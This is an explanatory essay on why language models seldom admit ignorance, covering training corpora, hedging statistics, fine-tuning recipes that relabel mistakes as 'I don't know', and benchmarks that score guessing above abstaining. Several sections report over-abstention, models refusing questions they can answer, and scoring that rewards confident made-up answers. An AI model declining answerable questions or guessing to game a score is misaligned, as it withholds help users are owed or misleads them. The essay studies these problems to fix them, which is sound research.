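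After people write something, websites and editors decide what stays visible. A Stack Exchange question receives almost three answers on average, and readers vote up the helpful ones. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) describes this voting as a way to curate information for future users. An "I don't know" gives readers nothing helpful to vote for. *Modeling Ambiguity, Subjectivity, and Diverging Viewpoints in Opinion Question Answering Systems* (2016) reports that an early collection of Amazon questions and answers kept only the top-voted answer to each question. The other answers were collected later for that paper. A commenter on mathbabe's blog post *my favorite kind of amazon qa* (2018) had asked Amazon to tell people who didn't know an answer that they needn't continue. The Gadgeteer, a product review site, blames Amazon's emails asking customers for answers for "stupid non-answers".

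Edited books and encyclopedias do record what nobody knows, but not the gaps in their writers' knowledge that research filled. A biographer who doesn't know a king's date of birth will look it up and write only the date, or write that the date is unknown if no source gives it. The corpus therefore contains plenty of examples of how to answer questions about things nobody knows, which may partly explain why the models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested did so well on one set of such questions.

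Cleaning the data removes more signs of ignorance. *Product Question Answering in E-Commerce* (2023) describes a widely used Amazon dataset that labels answers as "yes", "no" or "not sure". All of its questions, about 1.4 million, were answered, so it leaves out any that everyone ignored. For *Answering Product-Questions by Utilizing Questions from Other Contextually Similar Products* (2021), researchers collected 10 million questions with 20.7 million answers. They sorted the answers to yes/no questions into "yes", "no" and "maybe", then kept the majority answer for each question, so two yeses and a maybe became a yes. In *Modeling Ambiguity*, a program labelled answers as positive or negative, and the researchers kept only the half it was most confident about. This probably removed many noncommittal replies, which are hard to label either way.

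These choices make sense for predicting whether a mixer fits a cupboard, but they come from datasets built for particular tasks. Builders of general corpora clean their text differently. They commonly remove very short and repeated passages, which would include a bare "I don't know", but any estimate of how much admitted ignorance this removes would be a guess.

Survey data can lose their "don't knows" in the same way when researchers use them to judge language models. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had models answer as American voters and compared the results with the answers of 5,441 real voters. They counted only the real voters' substantive answers. This removed between 0.3% and 13.7% of the replies, depending on the question, and meant that the comparison did not penalize a model for never saying "don't know".

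Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, kept "don't know" answers and refusals in their survey data and found that models hardly ever reproduce them. They asked a version of Qwen3, an open-weight model, to answer as particular Europeans over 50 would. On a question about financial risk, the model never gave "don't know" or a refusal when it had about 175 of a person's other survey answers, and rarely gave either when it had only seven demographic facts. With only the demographic facts, it almost always calculated correctly that €2,000 grows to €2,420 in two years at 10% interest, whereas many of the real people made mistakes or said they didn't know. This fits the idea that models learn from text with little admitted ignorance in it. But the researchers suspect that training models to be accurate causes the pattern, and their experiment can't separate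 the two explanations.

### Counting expressions of doubt

A more direct test is to count expressions of doubt in the text. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) did this for the Stack Exchange part of the Pile, a public corpus that developers have often used for pretraining.

| Phrases, per million words | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |
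| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |

The hedges are about twice as common in answers as in questions on these sites, and the phrases of certainty are less than half as common. So people who answer questions express some of their doubts. The simple version of the argument, that people write mainly when they have something definite to say and their answers are therefore uniformly confident, is wrong.

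Zhou and colleagues did not count "I don't know", so their counts are compatible with a narrower claim, that people rarely write that they don't know something. Someone who writes "maybe it's the power supply" has still given an answer, and a model trained on that sentence learns to give one too, with a "maybe" in front. A count of hedges also partly measures politeness. When Zhou and colleagues read 100 uses of "I think" in answers, 25 were polite instructions or corrections, such as "I think this should work for you". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that people hedge more when they talk to a manager, a teacher or a parent.

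Phrases of certainty can be just as misleading. Of 100 uses of "I'm sure" in questions, 34 admitted ignorance or appealed for sympathy, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". Zhou and colleagues also looked at 100 uses of "100%", half from questions and half from answers. Only three expressed complete certainty, while 22 expressed doubt, typically as "I'm not 100% sure". In this small sample, doubt was more common in questions, with 14 cases against 8 in answers.

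Anyone who posts a sincere question is, in a sense, admitting to not knowing something, so forums are full of recorded ignorance. But that ignorance is in the questions, and a chatbot learns to write the replies. A corpus seems to lack people who have just heard a question and say that they can't answer it.

Models pick up such habits of wording. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, trivia questions followed by the start of an answer. On one set of questions, it got 42% right when the answer began "I'm certain it's" and 56% when it began "I would need to double check but maybe it's". If GPT-3 had used these phrases according to their literal meaning, it should have done at least as well after the confident one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that it was imitating its training text, where hedged phrases are more typical of answers.

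Ulmer and colleagues counted markers of doubt and certainty in public datasets and found that their frequencies varied between news, books, online comments and research papers. In samples of 10,000 examples from each of four fine-tuning datasets, strengtheners such as "certainly" outnumbered weakeners such as "maybe" in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. Ulmer and colleagues caution that the largest group in every dataset except Aya was markers that could be read either way, so a different rule for sorting them could change the balance. If the balance holds, expressions of confidence are more common relative to hedges in the fine-tuning examples than in the Stack Exchange answers, where hedges outnumbered phrases of certainty by four to one, though the two studies used different lists of phrases.

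The markers common in the public datasets are also fairly common in commercial chatbots' answers. Ulmer and colleagues report rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53, where 1 would mean the same order of frequency and 0 no relationship. They don't know whether the chatbots were trained on those datasets, and later stages of training also affect how often a model hedges.

Comparing languages also shows that how often a model voices doubt depends on much more than how much it knows. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports how often models hedge on questions whose answers they don't know. Llama-3.1 hedged on 51.5% of these questions in Arabic and 5.0% in English, and Qwen3.6 on 70.1% and 21.4%. The gap was smaller for gpt-oss-120B, at 15.7% and 9.6%, and Gemma-4-12B hardly hedged in either language. Different writing conventions could produce such gaps. A model trained on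 Classical Chinese, for example, seems to follow the rhetoric of its texts when it expresses doubt, according to *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026). But developers also do more of their later training in English, which could reduce hedging in that language.

### Writing with an AI at hand

People now often write with a chatbot open, which may change how much ignorance they admit. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. All participants got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that the AI's answers would usually be wrong.

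In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time. Those who could click to see an AI answer, which was always wrong, declined 3% of the time. In an earlier version with a live model, which failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, the rate fell from 36% to 6%. It also fell, from 35% to 1%, when the advice appeared on the screen without people asking for it.

Marcoccia and colleagues also tried paying people to be careful. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer, the same scoring as AA-Omniscience's net score. In the experiment that reminded people of these stakes before every question, the payments raised the rate of declining from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it, so people with AI still declined far less often.

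The advice made people worse at the task as well as more willing to attempt it. Without payments, they answered 27.5% of the questions correctly when they had no AI and 9.2% when they had it. Some of them must have given up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Marcoccia and colleagues ran a narrow test, with six questions about films and advice that was almost always wrong. When advice is usually right, it is often sensible to decline to answer less often, and they haven't tested whether declining would fall as steeply in that case. They also counted blank replies and random typing as declining, so not every case was an explicit "I don't know".

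Still, given this result, future text may contain even less admitted ignorance than today's. If AI advice cut admissions in the forum example by the same proportion as it cut declining to answer, from 44% to 3%, the 1.8 "don't know" posts would become about 0.12, and their share of all posts would fall from 8% to 0.6%. This extrapolates from people answering a researcher's question to people deciding whether to post, who may behave differently.

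AI may also remove questions from view. In *How to view customer's unanswered questions*, Seller_tXQzzjdT4H8ON reports that the page listing unanswered questions about a product stopped working after Amazon introduced Rufus, an AI that answers shoppers. This is one seller's experience, but lists of unanswered questions are among the few public records of what people don't know. Chatbots could also add admissions of ignorance that people would not have written, because their replies end up on the web and some recent models decline to answer far more often than older ones. It is unclear which effect will be larger.

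### Two ways to learn about the silent

Survey statisticians have two main remedies for informative nonresponse, and both need information from outside the answers they already have.

One way to estimate how many silent people don't know an answer is to go back and ask some of them. In 1946 Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, statisticians at the US Census Bureau, proposed mailing a cheap questionnaire to a large sample, then sending interviewers to a random selection of the people who hadn't replied. Those interviews are used to estimate the answers of everyone who didn't reply. On the forum, a researcher could interview 100 of the 978 silent readers, chosen at random. About 92 of them wouldn't know the answer, so the researcher would estimate that 92% of silent readers don't know it, or about 90% of all readers once the people who posted are included. With a margin of error of about 5 percentage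 points, the interviews would narrow the possible share of readers who don't know the answer from 0.18–98% to roughly 85–95%.

To estimate how many readers don't know something, a researcher needs a list of the readers, a way to reach them, and answers from nearly all of those chosen. If 100 were chosen, 30 refused, and 64 of the other 70 didn't know, the share of all readers who don't know could be anywhere from 64% to 94%, even before allowing for chance. The researcher also needs honest answers, and on a factual question can check them by asking those who say they know to give the answer.

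The other remedy is to model the decision to answer. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known method in the 1970s for problems such as estimating what women could earn when only those with jobs have a wage. If women who expect low pay tend to stay at home, the average wage of working women overstates what the others would earn.

Heckman's method uses two equations. One predicts a person's result y, such as a wage or a score on a test of knowledge, from characteristics x. The other predicts whether the result is observed at all, from characteristics z. Among the people whose results are observed, the expected result is

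E[y | x, z, observed] = xβ + ρσλ(zγ).

The term xβ is the predicted result for all people with characteristics x, whether or not they answered, and the rest is the correction for who answered. The correlation between the unmeasured reasons for answering and the unmeasured reasons for a high result is ρ, and σ is the spread of the unmeasured influences on the result. The function λ is large for people who, according to the second equation, were unlikely to answer, and close to zero for those almost certain to answer. If ρ is zero, whether someone answered is unrelated to their result once x and z are taken into account, and the correction disappears. If knowledgeable people are more likely to answer for reasons nobody measured, ρ is positive, and the method lowers its estimate for the population.

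This method also requires some record of who the silent people are, because the researcher has to know z for them too. It is reliable only if z includes something that affects whether people answer but not what they know. An email like Amazon's would work if the website sent it to randomly chosen readers, because it makes them more likely to reply without teaching them the answer. The method also assumes that the unmeasured influences follow a particular distribution, usually a bell curve, and the researcher can't fully check this against the data.

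Suppose the forum in the earlier example emails another 1,000 readers, chosen at random. The email doubles the share of posters among those who know the answer, from 20% to 40%, and raises the share who admit ignorance among those who don't to 2%. The forum then gets 40 answers and 18 admissions, and "don't know" rises from 8% of posts to 31%. Without further assumptions, the ignorant share of readers could still be anything from 1.8% to 96%. A selection model could use the difference between the emailed readers and the original ones to produce a single estimate, but nearly all the precision would come from its assumption about how reluctance to post is distributed. The estimate would depend less on that assumption if the email got more people to reply, and if everybody replied, the forum would have an ordinary survey.

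### A survey without a list

The comparison between a corpus and a survey also fails here, because a corpus has no list of people who were asked. A survey starts from such a list, and the system that Robinson and colleagues studied at least records when it requests a label and gets none. A website's registered members or page views might serve as a rough substitute, but novels and encyclopedia articles usually don't respond to a question, so nobody can count the people who didn't answer. A corpus therefore has no response rate, no nonrespondents to follow up, and no z to put into a selection model. Even Manski's limits can't be calculated without knowing that there were 1,000 readers.

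Polls and training text also serve different purposes. Pollsters want to know how common an opinion is, so each missing person matters. For learning facts, one knowledgeable writer is enough, and a forum thread is more useful when the 900 people who don't know the answer don't post to say so. The filters that remove admitted ignorance therefore also make the corpus a better source of knowledge, and undoing them completely would be undesirable. It also wouldn't produce the right behaviour, because a model that said "I don't know" to 90% of questions because 90% of readers would is no more honest than one that always answers.

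But here too, more text of the same kind won't supply the missing admissions of ignorance. Somebody has to ask questions and record the "don't knows" along with the answers. Developers can do this with the model itself, because they choose the questions and see every reply, including the wrong ones.

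## The first view: add admitted ignorance to the training data

A model that learns by imitation is unlikely to produce a reply it has hardly ever seen, such as "I don't know" in answer to a factual question. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argue that a model that sees only correct answers learns to guess, even when it has no relevant knowledge. If so, the obvious remedy is to add the missing replies to the training data. Reinforcement learning alone can't easily teach them, because it only strengthens replies the model already sometimes gives.

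A few thousand fine-tuning examples may be enough to teach a model a new way of replying, because models seem to get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining, while fine-tuning mainly changes how they use it. A model also replies to every question, unlike people who don't respond to a survey.

### Relabelling the model's own mistakes

The usual recipe starts with several thousand factual questions and an answer key. The developers put each question to the model and add it to a training set, paired with the correct answer if the model gave it and with "I don't know" if it didn't. They then fine-tune the model on this set so that it learns to answer the questions it got right and decline the ones it got wrong.

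Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2023 on LLaMA-13B, an early open-weight model from Meta, and two smaller models. They gave each model one attempt at each of 5,575 questions about facts such as a person's citizenship. They then fine-tuned the models and tested them on new questions, both about the same kinds of fact and about kinds not in the training set. For LLaMA-13B, their accuracy and answer rates work out as follows.

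| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of fact, ordinary fine-tuning | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| Same kinds of fact, mistakes relabelled | 38 | 6 | 56 |
| New kinds of fact, ordinary fine-tuning | 42 | 58 | 0 |
| New kinds of fact, mistakes relabelled | 23 | 7 | 70 |

On the new kinds of fact, relabelling avoided 51 wrong answers but lost 19 right ones. On the familiar kinds, it avoided 28 wrong answers and lost 28 right ones. The smallest model answered only 6% of the questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, and got 22% of those right, slightly worse than chance.

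The wording of the "I don't know" matters too. Zhang and colleagues used 16 phrases, including "There is much debate" and "It is impossible to know", from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023). That paper is about questions that nobody can answer, such as whether we are alone in the universe. When asked where Hippolyte Le Bas died, a model trained on these phrases replied that it was impossible to know. The reply avoided naming a wrong place, but it was still false, because Le Bas is known to have died in Paris.

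In the main version of their method, Zhang and colleagues kept the correct answer in every training example and added "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. A model trained this way adds one of these phrases to each answer, and the developer can decide how much doubt to accept. Keeping every correct answer preserves the information in the answer key, but it also trains the model on answers it couldn't already give, which can itself be harmful.

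One attempt is a rough test of knowledge, since a model may guess right once or slip on something it usually gets right. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), Cheng, Sun and colleagues therefore drew ten replies to each question from Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chatbot from 2023, and counted a question as known only if all ten were right. For the others, they wrote a fixed reply that the question was "beyond the scope of my knowledge". When told to admit when it didn't know, the original model gave a right answer or a justified refusal on 67% of 11,313 trivia questions. Fine-tuning raised this to 75%.

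Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, also drew ten replies per question, but their simplest rule counted a question as known if even one reply was right. If a model gets a question right five times out of ten, Yang and colleagues would count it as known and Cheng and colleagues as unknown, while Zhang and colleagues, who used a single attempt, could count it as either. There is no natural threshold, and the choice affects how cautious the model becomes.

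Yang and colleagues also tried a method that needs no cutoff. They turned each of the ten replies into a separate training example, keeping the right ones and replacing the wrong ones with an apology for being unable to answer. A question the model had answered correctly seven times out of ten therefore appeared seven times with an answer and three times with an apology. They used 8,000 trivia questions and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot. Their "prudence" score is the share of questions the retrained model declined out of those that neither it nor the original model answered correctly. Their "over-conservativeness" score is the share it declined out of those the original had answered correctly.

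| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Prudence on questions about 2023 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 34% | 12.5% | 29% |
| One right reply in ten counts as known | 48% | 10% | 34% |
| Each reply used as an example | 68% | 16% | 86% |

The last column comes from 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023, which the researchers chose so that the model couldn't know the answers. The model trained on all ten replies was also cautious on these questions, while the one trained by the simplest rule did little better than the original model with an instruction. So the amount of information in the labels seems to matter a good deal. The training barely affected other tasks. On requests such as summaries and creative writing, GPT-4 rated the original model's replies 8.62 out of 10 and the retrained model's 8.56.

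Meta used a version of the recipe for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the developers took a passage from the pretraining data, had Llama 3 write a factual question about it, and sampled several answers from the model. Llama 3 also judged the answers, and where they were consistently informative but wrong, it wrote a refusal, which became a training example. The developers' stated aim was to get the model to "know what it knows", not to add knowledge. Because the questions came from pretraining text, the developers could also find facts that the model had seen but couldn't recall.

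All these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how a current model would behave. The comparisons between labelling methods are more likely to still apply, because they depend on how fine-tuning works.

### Why another list of hard questions won't do

The labels need to match what each model knows, even though it would be simpler to use one list of difficult questions labeled "I don't know" for every model. Training a model to say "I don't know" to questions it can answer teaches it to withhold what it knows, while training it on correct answers to questions it can't answer teaches it to answer without a basis.

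*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) explains the second effect. When a model already connects a training question with its answer, fine-tuning can build on that connection. When the question is unfamiliar, the model can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like, which leads it to make the same guess whatever the particular question is. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would also make this guess when later asked other unfamiliar questions.

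They tested the prediction on Llama 2 with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers to both familiar and unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In a second set, the correct answers to the unfamiliar questions were always B or C. The model trained on the first set spread its guesses over all four letters when it knew little about a new question, while the model trained on the second moved towards an even split between B and C. Both models tended to answer familiar questions correctly.

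Kang and colleagues then used trivia questions to test whether the model learns when to decline or only how often. They made three training sets. The first had the correct answer to every question, the second had "I don't know" for the unfamiliar ones, and the third had the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned at random. As the questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers and the second said "I don't know" more often. The third said it about equally often however familiar the question was. Since the last two models had seen the phrase equally often, the difference must come from which questions it was attached to. A model therefore needs to see admissions of ignorance attached to the questions that are unfamiliar to it.

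Labels based on another model's mistakes are a poor substitute for labels based on the mistakes of the model being trained. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on labels based on the mistakes of Mistral and Baichuan, two other models of about the same size. In the table, a question counts as known if the model being trained had answered it correctly all ten times.

| Whose failures supplied the labels | Right | Wrong | Declined, not known | Declined, known |
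|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 29% | 6% | 46% | 19% |
| Mistral's | 18% | 3% | 51% | 28% |
| Baichuan's | 9% | 2% | 53% | 36% |

With Baichuan's labels, the model declined four questions it knew for every one it answered correctly. Some of this damage comes from the borrowed sets having more "I don't know" answers. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of attaching those answers to the wrong questions, whereas Kang and colleagues' random labels do.

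In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured the harm done by fine-tuning a model on correct answers it doesn't already know. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and questions about people, places and works. To find out what the model knew, they drew 170 replies to each question, using ten different prompts. They called a fact "unknown" if none of the replies was right, and "highly known" if the model's most likely reply was right with every prompt. Of the facts tested, 36% were unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

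The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and got worse at other questions as it did so. Gekhman and colleagues found that a simple formula described the results well:

accuracy on new questions (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k is the number of known training examples the model has learned, as a share of the training set, and u is the same for unknown ones. Learning an unknown fact did about as much harm as learning a known one did good. In the most extreme case, the researchers trained the model only on unknown facts. When they stopped at the best point, it still answered 96% of the highly known test questions correctly. When they continued until it had memorized the whole training set, this fell to 56%. The model had not just failed to admit ignorance but had begun to give wrong answers to questions it used to get right.

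The damage also spread to kinds of fact that were not in the training set, so learning where a place is could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns a general habit of answering without support from what it knows. There may also be a more specific cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a result by Sun and colleagues in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts. The model may then answer a question with a newly learned name that has nothing to do with the question.

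Developers can avoid most of this harm by stopping training early or removing the unknown facts from the training set, but neither teaches the model to decline to answer. Gekhman and colleagues therefore replaced the answers to the unknown facts with "I don't know" in a training set where half the facts were unknown. Without this relabelling, the model answered every test question and got 43% right. With it, the model answered 59% of the questions and got 62% of those right. For every 100 questions, the relabelled model gave about 35 fewer wrong answers and about 7 fewer right ones. Longer training did not lower its accuracy on the questions it answered, whereas the accuracy of the model trained on the true answers fell from 43% to 39%.

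This is the best evidence for the recipe, although it comes from one model and short factual questions. It also suggests a problem with the main version of R-Tuning, which keeps the true answers to questions the model got wrong. The harm that Gekhman and colleagues found came mostly after many passes through the training set, and Zhang and colleagues made only one, so their results may not show it.

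### Starting before fine-tuning

If the gap begins in the corpus, developers might do better to intervene before fine-tuning. In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) added an "I don't know" token to the vocabularies of several models and continued their pretraining on about a billion tokens of ordinary text. They changed the target prediction whenever a model's most likely next token was wrong, without adding any admissions of ignorance to the text.

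In ordinary pretraining, the whole target goes to the token that actually comes next. In Cohen and colleagues' method, a share λ goes to the new token and the remaining 1 − λ to the actual one, where

λ = ½ × (1 − probability of the actual token / probability of the likeliest token).

Suppose a model reads "Paris is the capital of" and gives "Germany" a probability of 0.6 and "France" 0.3. Then λ is ½ × (1 − 0.5), or 0.25, so the target is 75% "France" and 25% "I don't know". If "France" had been the most likely token, λ would be zero, and an extra penalty would discourage the model from using the new token. Because of the ½ in the formula, the new token's share of the target never exceeds the correct token's. But when a model is guessing, the correct token differs from sentence to sentence, while the "I don't know" token is always the same, so its share can build up until it becomes the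 most likely prediction.

Mistral-7B, the largest model in the experiment, still got 52% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA right, while its wrong answers fell from 48% to about 20%. On PopQA, where the original model knew much less, wrong answers fell from about 65% to 6%, but right answers also fell, from 36% to 21%. A simpler method, which draws several answers from the original model and accepts one only if most of them agree, kept about as many right answers on both sets but let through somewhat more wrong ones. The new token didn't work for the two smallest models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, because their training broke down.

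Cohen and colleagues point out that their method also treats a wrong guess about an ordinary word as a sign of ignorance. After "She put the keys on the", a model may predict "table" when the next word is "shelf", though there was no fact to know. They suggest applying the method only to words such as names. The method is also only partly a change to the training data, since it changes the target used in the loss and leaves the text as it was.

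A more literal version of the first view would add synthetic admissions of ignorance to the pretraining corpus. Their writers couldn't know in advance which facts the model would fail to learn, a problem that fine-tuning avoids. The added text might make "I don't know" a more familiar reply, but Kang and colleagues' results with random labels suggest that familiarity alone wouldn't teach a model when to use it.

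### Labels that go out of date

The recipe records what the model didn't know when the developers tested it, but later training changes what the model knows. The model may learn new facts, forget old ones or get better at recalling what it learned in pretraining. The data may then include "I don't know" labels for questions the model can answer.

Labels can become outdated even during the fine-tuning that uses them. Before any fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues' LLaMA-13B got 42% of the questions about familiar kinds of fact right, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 67%. Labels based on the earlier mistakes would have marked as unknown many questions that the model was about to become able to answer. This may be why relabelling reduced the number of right answers so much in that experiment. But some of the increase could come from better guessing, for instance if the model had learned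 which languages are common, so the number of outdated labels is uncertain.

One solution is to repeat the test. This mainly takes computing time, because the questions can stay the same and a program can compare the new replies with the key. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million replies to sort their dataset, but ten replies per question would take far less computing time. Repeating the test works better late in training, when fewer changes are still to come. Cohen and colleagues' method avoids the problem differently, by calculating λ from the model's current predictions at every step.

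### Declining too much

Over-abstention, or declining questions the model can answer, is the objection with the most evidence. In Cheng and colleagues' test, 45% of the questions counted as known for Llama-2-7b-chat under a strict standard. After fine-tuning, the model declined more than two in five of these, or 19% of all the questions. This understates the problem, because the standard treats a question the model gets right nine times out of ten as unknown, so declining it counts as correct.

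A strict standard may also remove useful training examples. Gekhman and colleagues found that the best examples for fine-tuning were facts that the model got right only with some prompts. Training on these gave 70% accuracy on similar facts, compared with 60% from training only on facts the model knew well, and accuracy on well-known facts hardly changed. Cheng and colleagues' rule would relabel many such facts as "I don't know".

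Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran into the problem more recently in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. As a first step before reinforcement learning, they trained Granite-3.3-2B, a small IBM model, with its mistakes relabelled as "I don't know", and it then gave that answer about 60% of the time. On maths problems, a harsh enough penalty for declining during reinforcement learning reduced this to 5%, but the model then got only 25% right, compared with 46% before any training. Maths results were better when "I don't know" was placed on a random 30% of the training questions instead. With the same reward for declining, the model trained on random labels got 35% right and 26% wrong, while the one trained on its own mistakes got 21% right and 34% wrong.

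This seems to contradict Kang and colleagues, who found that random labels did not teach a model when to decline. But Jha and colleagues did not use equal numbers of "I don't know" labels in their comparison, and they blame the excess for the worse result. They suggest keeping such labels between 20% and 30% of the training set. Their test set also had only about 100 questions, so the comparison needs repeating before it is strong evidence against choosing labels based on the model's mistakes.

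Several changes to the method make a model less likely to decline questions it can answer. Cheng and colleagues trained on pairs of replies. For a known question, the right answer was the better reply and "I don't know" the worse one. For an unknown question, "I don't know" was better than the model's wrong answer. This raised right answers from 29% to 39%, while justified refusals fell from 46% to 39%. But on a different set of questions, taken from real Google searches, right answers and justified refusals together came to 67%, against 70% with ordinary fine-tuning. Using a larger model also helped. With ordinary fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter version declined 11% of questions despite knowing the answer, compared with 19% for the small version.

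Another option is to keep the answer and add a phrase saying how likely it is to be correct. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, asked Google's Gemini 1.0 models whether each of their own answers was true and used the probability of "true" as a measure of confidence. They adjusted this measure using a small set of questions with known answers, converted it into phrases such as "highly unlikely", and fine-tuned the models to add the phrases to their answers. On new questions of the same kind, the phrases matched the actual rate of correct answers well, especially when they came after the answer. This method avoids over-abstention because the model always answers, but the reader still receives every wrong answer and has to take the warning seriously.

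### Learning a phrase instead of a limit

A model could also do well on these tests without learning much about its own knowledge. If it had failed on many training questions about minor architects, it might learn to say "I don't know" whenever a question mentions an architect. It would then decline questions about famous buildings but still make up answers about minor composers.

Tests on new material are evidence against the simplest version of this. Zhang and colleagues' model declined selectively on kinds of fact that were not in its fine-tuning data, and the caution that Yang and colleagues' model learned from trivia carried over to questions about recent research papers. Yang and colleagues also tested their model on 1,000 questions that it had generated itself and could almost certainly answer. The version trained on all ten replies declined only 9% of these, so it had not simply learned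 to decline anything outside the trivia set.

However, *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) reports that fine-tuning for honesty often carried over poorly to new kinds of question. Some of the most impressive scores also come from questions that a model can recognize by an unfamiliar name alone. Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned LLaMA-13B declined 98% of questions about invented things, such as the lifespan of an animal called the Leogoteo, while the ordinarily fine-tuned model declined 2%. Declining a question about an obscure detail of a famous person's life is harder, because the name is familiar and only the fact is missing. A useful test would include questions about both well-known and obscure facts for the same people, so that the model couldn't rely on the name.

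Training on a wider range of material might help the behaviour carry over to new situations. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments on ethical conduct, not factual knowledge, in older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test with fictional dilemmas. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

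This makes it more plausible that documents and stories about admitting ignorance honestly could change how a model behaves on questions unlike those in its training set. They could give it a more general reason to decline than a list of trivia questions does. But a model can apply an ethical principle to a new dilemma by reading the dilemma, whereas nothing in a question about somebody's birthday indicates whether the model knows the date. Stories might make a model more willing to admit ignorance, but developers would still need the model's own right and wrong answers to check that it was declining the right questions.

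## The second view: change what training rewards

Examples can show a model how to decline, but the model may soon stop declining if later training gives it no credit for doing so. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training usually gives none. Their theorem implies that pretraining will produce some errors, and they argue that these errors survive later training because of how answers are scored. Developers train and compare models on tests that treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so the obvious remedy is to change the scoring.

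### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of getting a birthday right can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from declining. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best reply under this kind of scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. A model that always guesses will outscore one that knows just as much but declines when unsure, as in Mondak's example from knowledge surveys.

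Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The nine included GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench, in which models repair real software. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. The rating model is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a made-up answer. AA-Omniscience, which subtracts points for wrong answers, came out later that year, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that extra tests of this kind will help much while the main ones reward guessing.

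Training often uses the same rule as the benchmarks. The standard reward for reasoning models is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't (Damani, Puri and colleagues, *Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2025).

Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The test's designers choose a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right can then expect the following score from answering:

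p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The average score from answering is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). A model that is 60% likely to be right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline. At 80% it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives 9.

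The rule is older than language models. In a 1970 paper, C. K. Chow analyzed when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives Chow's threshold for a penalty λ as λ/(1 + λ), which is the same rule solved for t.

Kalai and colleagues list several exams for people that also use negative marking: the Indian entrance exams JEE, NEET and GATE, the American AMC maths competitions, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. The penalty can be mild. The old SAT took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question, which puts the threshold at 20%, the chance that a blind guess is right. Blind guessing gained nothing on average, but a student who could rule out one option was still better off guessing.

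Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty for wrong answers, as exams do. A single model can then do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. Otherwise, the ranking of bold and cautious models depends on an undisclosed penalty.

### What human raters prefer

The evidence suggests that training on human feedback makes the problem worse, even though people could prefer an honest "I'm not sure" to a wrong answer. In this kind of training, a reward model trained to predict people's preferences usually scores the answers.

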